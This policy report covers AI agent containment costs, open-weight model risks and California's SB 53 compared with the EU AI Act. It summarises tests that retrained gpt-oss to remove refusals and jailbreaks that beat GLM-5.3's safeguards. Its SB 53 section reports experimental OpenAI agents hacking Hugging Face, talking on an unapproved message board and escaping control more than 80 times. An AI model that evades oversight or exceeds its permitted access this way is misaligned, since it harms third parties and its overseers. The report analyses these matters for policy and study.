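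Working out the shares can be difficult. The Five Eyes agencies describe a case in which several agents each make part of the decision to approve a payment, so nobody can tell which one caused the error. A small cleaning firm waiting for its money should not have to work that out. The hospital could promise to pay suppliers' losses first and then recover the money from its software provider under their contract. Insurance could cover larger losses, but the Singapore companion report describes methods for pricing agent failures and assigning responsibility as still at an early stage.

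### Monitoring that a clinic can afford

Much of the cost of monitoring is fixed. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about 4.5 full-time staff before holidays. At an assumed £50,000 each, that comes to £225,000 a year.

| | Yearly payments to suppliers | Cost of its own monitoring | Cost if 100 clinics share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | £48 million | 0.5% of payments | – |
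| Clinic | £480,000 | 47% of payments | 0.5% of payments |

The cost estimate for a shared desk is optimistic, because a desk serving 100 clinics would receive more alerts and need more people. Even if it cost several times as much, each clinic would pay far less than it would for its own desk.

Some of the guidance already allows or encourages sharing. The companion report allows cloud platforms or independent operators to run the monitoring, and the Canadian government guide encourages departments to use common systems where appropriate. Microsoft wants wider access to AI tools for defending against cyberattacks. A regional health authority or a group of schools could similarly buy shared monitoring. The main danger is that a mistake at the shared service would affect every member at once, so each would still need its own way to cut off its agent.

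Clinics can also use limits instead of having staff monitor an agent. If the agent only drafts payments and a clerk releases them the next morning, no one needs to watch it overnight. A low daily cap on payments at the bank costs almost nothing. These measures slow the agent down, but a clinic with 20 invoices a week will hardly notice.

The Frontier Model Forum expects more skilled users to be better able to apply agents to sensitive or high-stakes work. That is sensible for safety, but skill is harder to share than software, so organisations with security specialists will get the most valuable uses first.

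### Whether strict requirements slow useful adoption

Every approval step reduces the time an agent saves. The Five Eyes agencies accept this trade-off and advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest that some repetitive work would be better eliminated than automated.

Casper and Mindermann see less of a conflict, because doubts about reliability and security are already holding back the use of agents. On this view, trusted controls would speed up adoption. That is plausible for a hospital board that will not approve an agent without a tested off switch, but less convincing for a clinic that is willing to use the agent today and can't afford the paperwork.

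The burden of containment planning would fall hardest on the organisations with the most to gain from AI agents. A practice manager who does the accounts in the evening benefits more from an automated assistant than a hospital with a finance department does, but has less time to write a containment plan. Regulators could avoid much of this burden by tying requirements to what an agent can do. A clinic whose agent only drafts payments might need a named owner, a spending cap at the bank and a phone number for suppliers. Independent monitoring and regular drills would become compulsory only if the agent could release money itself.

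## Open-weight models, which cannot be recalled

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Publishing the weights spreads access more widely than any vetting scheme, but it removes most means of containing harm. In December 2026, the best open model was about three months behind the best public closed one. When OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models in 2025, it found little added danger in publishing them. Open models can now build working cyberattacks, and developers still have no reliable safeguard that works after users alter the model.

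### What publication removes

A closed model runs on servers that its developer controls, so Anthropic could cut off Fable 5 worldwide within hours in June. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run their own copies, which the developer cannot disable by closing accounts or deleting the download page. Filters on requests and answers are separate programs, so anyone running the model can leave them out. Refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the model, but a user can train them away. In a report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one leading model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

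This permanence also benefits users. No company or government can take back a model that a hospital has already downloaded, so a sudden withdrawal like the one in June would not interrupt the hospital's work. But any precautions must be taken before publication or put in place outside the model.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Developers of earlier open models had reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that such figures describe only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. They imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars for computing but no ability to build a similar model from scratch. They then retrained the larger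 gpt-oss model for three purposes:

- **Compliance.** They rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities survived.
- **Biology.** They trained it with a web browser on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors.
- **Hacking.** They trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, with a browser and standard security tools.

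Retraining made the most difference in biology. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version beat the expert baseline of about 20%, though it remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints.

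OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" capability level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was also below that level.

The decision to publish also relied on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those other models, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. But they used simple tools and fairly small training sets, and a determined attacker might do better. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release, although the paper gives enough detail for others to criticise the method.

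### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can try to keep a model from ever learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by using an automated filter to remove text about dual-use biology from training data, then training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

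The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it. Filtering therefore protects best against a person who does not know what to look for. It also hinders legitimate research, because a model that is hard for an attacker to retrain is also hard for a vaccine laboratory to retrain. Anthropic could narrow Fable 5's biology filter after two months, but restoring missing knowledge to a published model is harder.

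OpenAI's attempt at filtering had less effect. The company removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. The most likely explanation is that a model can learn a subject from half the usual text, so a filter has to be thorough. Filtering would probably work less well against hacking. Wallace and colleagues traced most of gpt-oss's failures at hacking to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which developers want to fix anyway to improve ordinary programming.

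Research in 2026 has not produced a dependable alternative. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a middle path between full openness and secrecy, describes training methods that make safeguards harder to remove as promising but at an early stage. In February, Bengio and colleagues noted that major developers had begun to use such methods, but that nobody knew how well they worked against real attackers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that unlearning has tended to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, and that very little further training can undo the best current methods. Proposals for mathematically guaranteed limits remain untested on the largest models.

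What people expect of developers has changed more than the safeguards have. Casper and Mindermann now say that a worst-case assessment of an open model requires testing it after malicious retraining, as OpenAI did. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the unsolved problems into five stages, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, so making models better at refusing harmful requests would address only some of them.

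### Staged release and the case of GLM-5.3

A developer can give a model to defenders before publishing it. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that the model went first to trusted partners, alongside a service that scans code for flaws. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) also reports that the company screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. People who run their own copy can skip the screening and monitoring, so the training is the only one of these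 safeguards that remains.

That training did not hold up well. The model was public by the end of September, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others also found the model unusually capable. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation called it the most cyber-capable open model so far. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model.

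The staged release gave defenders about six weeks at most, which was too short for the repairs they needed to make. Many of the flaws Anthropic had reported by May still had no known patch in November, by which time anyone could download a model that builds exploits. A longer delay would have helped only if someone had also paid people to write and install the patches.

### Rules for companies that host or use open models

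Most people will never run the largest open models themselves, because the hardware costs too much. According to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the top of a general index, and the best for a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. Many users therefore rely on a hosting company, which can check identities, filter requests and close accounts much as Anthropic does. A business that builds a chatbot on an open model can also add its own filter.

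Governments could require such measures for services open to the public. The rules would stop casual misuse and protect ordinary customers, but they would not stop a criminal group or an intelligence service from running a model on its own servers. Websites that distribute models could refuse to host altered copies, though versions of many open models with their refusals removed were already public in 2025.

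### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open models lag behind closed ones. He takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the date when a public closed model first reached that score.

| 3 December 2026 | Score | When closed models reached that score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model | 368 | – |
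| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model (Chinese) | 337 | 93 days earlier |
| Amazon Ergo, the best US open model | 323 | 177 days earlier |

The gap widens every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The measure also leaves out models that companies keep private, so the gap to the true frontier is larger.

Open models are further behind closed ones in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6–7 months earlier. A developer that withholds a dangerous ability can therefore expect to delay its spread by only months, unless other developers withhold it too.

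### Who benefits from open models

The most obvious attraction of open-weight models is their price. On 1 September, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60% as much, according to Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers choose among models more actively than most people do, so open models have a smaller share of all use than they do on OpenRouter.

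The House report gives examples of American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One assistant built on Qwen handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so most of the financial benefit in these cases went to the American companies.

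Open models also reach people whom commercial developers have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Mozilla advocates for open models and chose these examples, and it gives no measure of how much the farmers' harvests improved. Still, farmers without a subscription or an internet connection could hardly use a service that requires both.

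Running a model locally can also protect privacy. A clinic can keep its patients' records on its own machines instead of sending them to an AI company, though it has to secure those machines itself. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty with open models, and 27% named the cost of infrastructure. Open models were also 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach everyday use.

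Free weights therefore help most where someone can pay for hardware and maintenance, or where a small model is good enough. But small models often have weak safeguards in African languages.

### The House chairs' case against Chinese models

In November, the Republican chairs of the two House committees warned that American companies' use of Chinese open models could repeat the country's experience with Huawei. Small carriers bought Huawei's network equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. The chairs expect models to be harder to find than equipment, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products.

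The chairs' economic argument is that Chinese developers run at heavy losses with state support, copy abilities from American models by collecting those models' answers through fraudulent accounts, and have begun to tighten their licences now that customers depend on them. On security, the chairs say that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect, and that GLM-5.3 gives attackers powerful tools. They also cite breaches at several large South Korean banks in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

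*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main remedies among the report's 12 recommendations. The chairs want an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a "bill of materials" that records which models a product contains. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies supported their diagnosis, saying that companies and utilities will always ignore security for a lower initial cost.

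The ban is the weakest of these remedies against attackers, who do not follow American purchasing rules. It would not have protected the South Korean banks. The comparison with Huawei is also limited, because a supplier can change network equipment through updates or stop supporting it, but Alibaba cannot alter or switch off the copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers. China could withhold future versions, and the price of hosted services could rise, as DeepSeek's did in August, but customers would still have the old weights and could pay another company to run them.

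Hidden behaviour is a better reason for caution, since a company that controls its copy of a model may still not know how the model will act in unusual conditions. That is a reason to test models and record their origin when they are used in power grids or by military suppliers. It is a weaker reason to exclude Qwen from a federal contractor's routine office work, especially if the contractor is small and the alternative costs more.

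The chairs do not oppose open models as such. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), presents the problem as a forced choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. An American programme would address the worries about dependence and hidden loyalties. But if it produced a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, criminals could download that one too.

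### Restriction or resilience

Supporters of restriction argue that some abilities are too dangerous to publish. Casper and Mindermann warn that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were open, even with safeguards. The argument is strongest when developers are unsure whether a model is dangerous, because they can publish a withheld model later but cannot recall a published one. Waiting also deprives people of a model they would have used, so this is a better argument for a delay while tests continue than for permanent secrecy.

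Critics reply that restriction concentrates power. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, choose who may use their least restricted hacking models. Mozilla compares today to the time when one company tried to control access to the web. Critics also say that restriction fails once a rival publishes a comparable model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and about five months later anyone could download a model with similar skills.

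If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, society needs to withstand their misuse. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made an early version of this case, calling for ways to avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour a broad set of defences, with making models behave well as just one of them, and say that resilience is "the most neglected component today" and must become central. Their argument is about advanced AI in general. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and they do not say that developers should publish everything.

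Resilience is also slow to build and needs money that governments have been reluctant to provide. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* acknowledges this, while arguing against restrictions on what companies may release. The backlog of unpatched software shows how slow building resilience can be.

### Testing both sides with marginal risk

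Marginal risk can settle part of this dispute:

Marginal risk = harm expected if the developer publishes − harm expected if it does not

The answer depends on what attackers could otherwise use. GLM-5.3 did not advance the state of the art in hacking, because Mythos Preview was older and about as good. But criminals could not apply for access to Mythos Preview. They had older open models and whatever help they could get by jailbreaking closed ones. If Claude's safeguards resist attack as well as Anthropic's tests suggest, GLM-5.3 gave criminals considerably more hacking ability than they had before. It also helped honest defenders whom the vetting schemes exclude, and a fair assessment has to count the attacks they prevent.

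The argument that rivals will publish anyway works only once a rival has published a model with the same abilities. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, an American open model with the same hacking skills would add little danger and would give companies another supplier. The first developer to publish can still argue that a rival was only weeks away.

Resilience is a weaker substitute for restriction in biology than in software. A software patch can reach millions of machines within days of being written, so a few months' delay can prevent many attacks. Vaccines take longer to develop and distribute, and some pathogens have no vaccine. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence before it publishes a model that could help create a pathogen.

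When developers assess marginal risk one release at a time, they can overlook how small increases add up. Suppose each new open model makes attackers 5% more capable than the last one did. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet after ten releases attackers are 63% more capable. Wallace and colleagues recognised this danger and advised developers to consider absolute risk too. That would mean agreeing in advance on a level of capability beyond which nobody should publish a model, however small the latest increase. Neither American nor Chinese developers could keep to such a limit for long if the other group ignored it, which is why Casper and Mindermann call the management of open-weight risks an "area of mutual interest".

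## California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 to the few companies that train the largest AI models. It mainly addresses catastrophic risks. The EU AI Act covers far more uses of AI, including hiring and lending, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed most of its rules for those uses until December 2027. Both laws also contain measures to spread AI's benefits, but these are weaker than the limits they place on AI. California has not funded the public computing cluster described in SB 53, and the EU's binding measures on access mostly help small companies.

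### Who SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that adapts someone else's huge open-weight model appears to fall outside the law, because it did not use that much computing power itself.

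The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
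- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage, and it excludes a model's answer if people could find much the same information elsewhere. It also leaves out most of the harms that AI users have experienced so far. A filter that blocks harmless posts in one dialect falls far below the threshold, as does a chatbot that fails a teenager in crisis. California addresses the chatbot problem separately in SB 243.

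### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors, secures its model weights and responds to critical safety incidents. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. But the company chooses its own standard, so it can comply by following a weak framework. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the bill requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

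*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this design as a way to gather evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them choose their precautions while public bodies check their claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. That duty is valuable because a model can cause damage before its release, as OpenAI's experimental agents did in July.

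A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
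- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

Only the last of these can occur before anyone is hurt. The reports are confidential, and the office will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027 at the earliest.

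### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on each complaint. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

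*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company in the "large" category, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, so one fine would hardly deter it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents.

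### The hack that fell below the threshold

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The known harm was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The deception clause is more arguable, because the agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. But the state would have had to find that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

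Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Wiener told Pho that settling for a narrow law was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 too, but a month after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’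 summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. These allegations remain unproven.

Some of the evidence in the case might still support a claim under SB 53, which forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. California's unfair competition law also allows suits over business conduct that another law prohibits.

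The figure of 80 is the best evidence that the reporting threshold is too high. SB 53 is supposed to help the government learn about new dangers, yet the state learned of these incidents through an investigation. Officials can learn from near misses before anyone gets hurt. A lower threshold would also bring in many trivial reports, and the Office of Emergency Services would need enough staff to sort them.

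On 18 November, Newsom released proposals for a stricter law. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout development and deployment, expand incident reporting and have companies' containment plans verified. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, a power SB 53 doesn't give any official. The proposals are not yet law.

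### CalCompute, a public cluster that nobody has built

SB 53 also describes a way to share AI's benefits through CalCompute, a proposed public cloud computing cluster for research and innovation in the public interest. It would be a fully owned and hosted platform, with staff to run it and train its users, preferably within the University of California.

A consortium of 14 unpaid members was to design the cluster. Four would come from universities and national laboratories, three from labour organisations and three from public-interest groups, and four would be technical experts. Their report, due by 1 January 2027, was to cover costs, funding and governance, and recommend how to choose which users and projects would get computing time. That choice would largely determine who benefits, because even if the cluster were formally open to everyone, well-known laboratories with experienced grant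 writers could still get most of the time.

The CalCompute section takes effect only when the legislature funds it, which it has not done. CalCompute was dropped from the state budget during a review in May, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). An independent group already working with the Government Operations Agency then formed its own consortium with the agency's approval. The consortium, which includes researchers from seven California universities, is surveying the state's computing resources and plans to report by 1 January. Because it is a volunteer group, SB 53's membership rules, including the three seats for labour, do not apply to it.

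In November, the agency recommended a publicly owned CalCompute that would let independent researchers test advanced AI systems. It proposed funding the cluster with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verifiers, which would spare the state budget but might raise little money. If developers paid verifiers $50 million a year, a 10% surcharge would raise $5 million. Daniel Romo, who directs the consortium, supports the recommendations but told StateScoop that safety oversight is only a small part of what communities need.

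In June, Newsom announced a contract that gives state agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price, but it does not directly help the universities and charities that CalCompute was meant to serve. SB 53's safety rules took effect without new public money because companies bear most of the cost. CalCompute needs an appropriation, and lawmakers could leave it unfunded without repealing any part of the law.

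### What the EU Act covers in December 2026

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024 and regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which lawyers call the AI Omnibus, amended it on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the rules for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement systems now take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

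| Tier | Examples | Main rule | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Social scoring, harmful manipulation | Nobody may sell or use the system | In force; two new bans began on 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk because of its use | Hiring, education, credit scoring | Checks before sale, human oversight, monitoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because of the product it is in | Some medical devices | Similar checks, alongside product safety law | From 2 August 2028 |
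| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must know they are dealing with AI | Since August 2026, with extra time for marking some AI-made content |
| Everything else | Spam filters, most video games | No special safety duties | – |

The new bans cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or depictions of child sexual abuse, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment also delays the Act's high-risk rules by 16 months, which gives companies more time to prepare but makes people applying for jobs and loans wait longer for protection. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, explains that lawmakers rushed the amendment through before the original deadline for those rules.

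Sorting AI systems by use can leave powerful ones out of the high-risk category. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most AI agents fall under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that pays a hospital's suppliers could lose the hospital a lot of money, but paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### From human oversight to recall

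For high-risk systems, the Act will legally require much of what a containment plan contains. The "provider", usually the developer, must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. The "deployer", the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to competent people who have the authority to intervene. The Act includes a warning about overreliance on automated advice but no limit on how many decisions one person may review, so it does not prevent approval fatigue. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the oversight rules ill-suited to agents meant to work largely on their own.

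After selling a system, the provider must keep collecting data on its performance for as long as it is in use. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes systems already in use out of service. A provider can therefore repair a small fault without cutting off every customer. But the Act does not require the provider to offer a substitute, so a clinic that depends on a recalled system needs its own backup.

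The two laws share a standard reporting deadline of 15 days but differ in what companies must report.

| Event | SB 53, now in force | EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury from a critical safety incident | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| A death | 15 days, if the event is a critical safety incident | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, if the event is a critical safety incident | 2 days |
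| Breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | No report | 15 days |

The EU periods are upper limits. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it.

### The largest general-purpose models

Separate EU rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them. They must also reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice details these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code requires extensive precautions against misuse, while the Act covers misuse relatively little.

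The European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers. California has no comparable power under SB 53. However, SB 53 expressly covers risks from internal use, while the EU Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. An incident like the Hugging Face attack could fall outside both laws, because the damage was too small for SB 53 to apply and the experimental models that carried it out were still in testing, which the EU Act generally excludes.

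### Rights assessments, sandboxes and help for small firms

Before using a high-risk system, some deployers will have to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt. Deployers must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation closest to the people at risk therefore does some of the containment planning. The start date for this duty moves to December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

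The Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. These differ from the technical sandboxes that confine agents. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for any harm to others. This is fair because the public should not have to bear the losses from a start-up's experiment.

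Small firms can also submit simpler technical documentation, and assessors must take their size into account when setting fees. The maximum fine for a large company that breaches the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000.

### A hiring system that rejects disabled applicants

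Suppose a supermarket chain with stores in California and Spain uses software to rank job applicants. The software gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment history, and so rejects many who took time off for medical treatment. A rejected applicant discovers the pattern.

SB 53 would not address the applicant's lost job opportunity. Even if the software ran on a frontier model, that loss would be neither a serious injury nor property damage under the law, so the developer would have nothing to report. The applicant would have to use California's employment discrimination law instead.

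If the software first went on sale in the EU after the high-risk rules begin, the AI Act would apply at several points:

1. **Before the sale**, the developer would have to examine its data for bias, document the system and assess its own compliance. For hiring software, the Act does not normally require an outside assessor.
2. **Before use**, the supermarket would not need a fundamental-rights assessment, because it is a private employer. A public hospital using the same software would.
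3. **During use**, the supermarket would have to tell applicants about the system, assign trained overseers and keep its logs for at least six months.
4. **After the discovery**, it would have to suspend the system and inform the developer and the authorities. The developer would have up to 15 days to report a breach of equality law, and would have to correct, disable or recall the software.
5. **The applicant** could complain to the authorities and ask the supermarket to explain the software's role in the decision. The Act itself provides no compensation.

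None of these high-risk duties applies in December 2026. Until they do, the Spanish applicant has to rely mainly on existing laws against disability discrimination, which can provide compensation but require someone to notice the pattern and bring a claim. Software already on sale when the rules begin will generally remain exempt until the developer significantly changes its design, so people rejected by today's hiring systems may have to wait until well after 2027 for the duties' protection.

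To check whether software rejects disabled people more often, a company needs to know which applicants are disabled, but European privacy law restricts the use of such data. A change in the Omnibus that is already in force could help. It gives more companies a legal basis for using sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, as IAPP explains. This partly answers Shah's objection that a ban on using sex or religion could stop an audit for discrimination, although it doesn't require companies to carry out such audits.

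### Whether the EU's measures on access are binding

Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act falls short on distributing the benefits of AI agents equitably. One way to test this criticism is to check whether the Act addresses access mainly through voluntary provisions.

The EU AI Act mostly relies on voluntary measures to spread AI's benefits to the general public. It encourages voluntary codes of conduct on inclusive design, accessibility and the needs of vulnerable people, and its preamble encourages governments to support AI for socially beneficial purposes. Neither gives a poor household, a rural clinic or a school a right to use an AI system, and the Act does not redistribute any of the income that AI creates.

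Several provisions on access are binding, though. High-risk systems must meet existing EU accessibility standards for disabled people. Member states must set up the sandboxes and offer small firms priority access and training. The criticism is too broad if it covers every kind of access, but these binding provisions mostly benefit companies that build or sell AI. Small firms might pass the benefit on by charging less or by making products that large companies neglect, but the Act does not require them to.

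The EU AI Act does more to protect people from AI than to give them access to it. Once its rules on credit, education and public services apply, they should make it harder for AI to shut people out of things they need, but they do little for people who lack access to a useful AI agent.

### Whether compliance costs favour large firms

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, like the cost of monitoring an agent, so it falls hardest on small firms. If start-ups give up or sell themselves to larger rivals, rules meant to restrain powerful companies could make them more powerful, and customers would have fewer alternatives.

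SB 53's thresholds largely resolve this objection. The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a company with over $500 million in revenue can afford to publish a safety plan. The thresholds also make it less likely that OpenAI asked for a stricter law to burden start-ups, because most start-ups would remain exempt unless the amendments lowered the thresholds.

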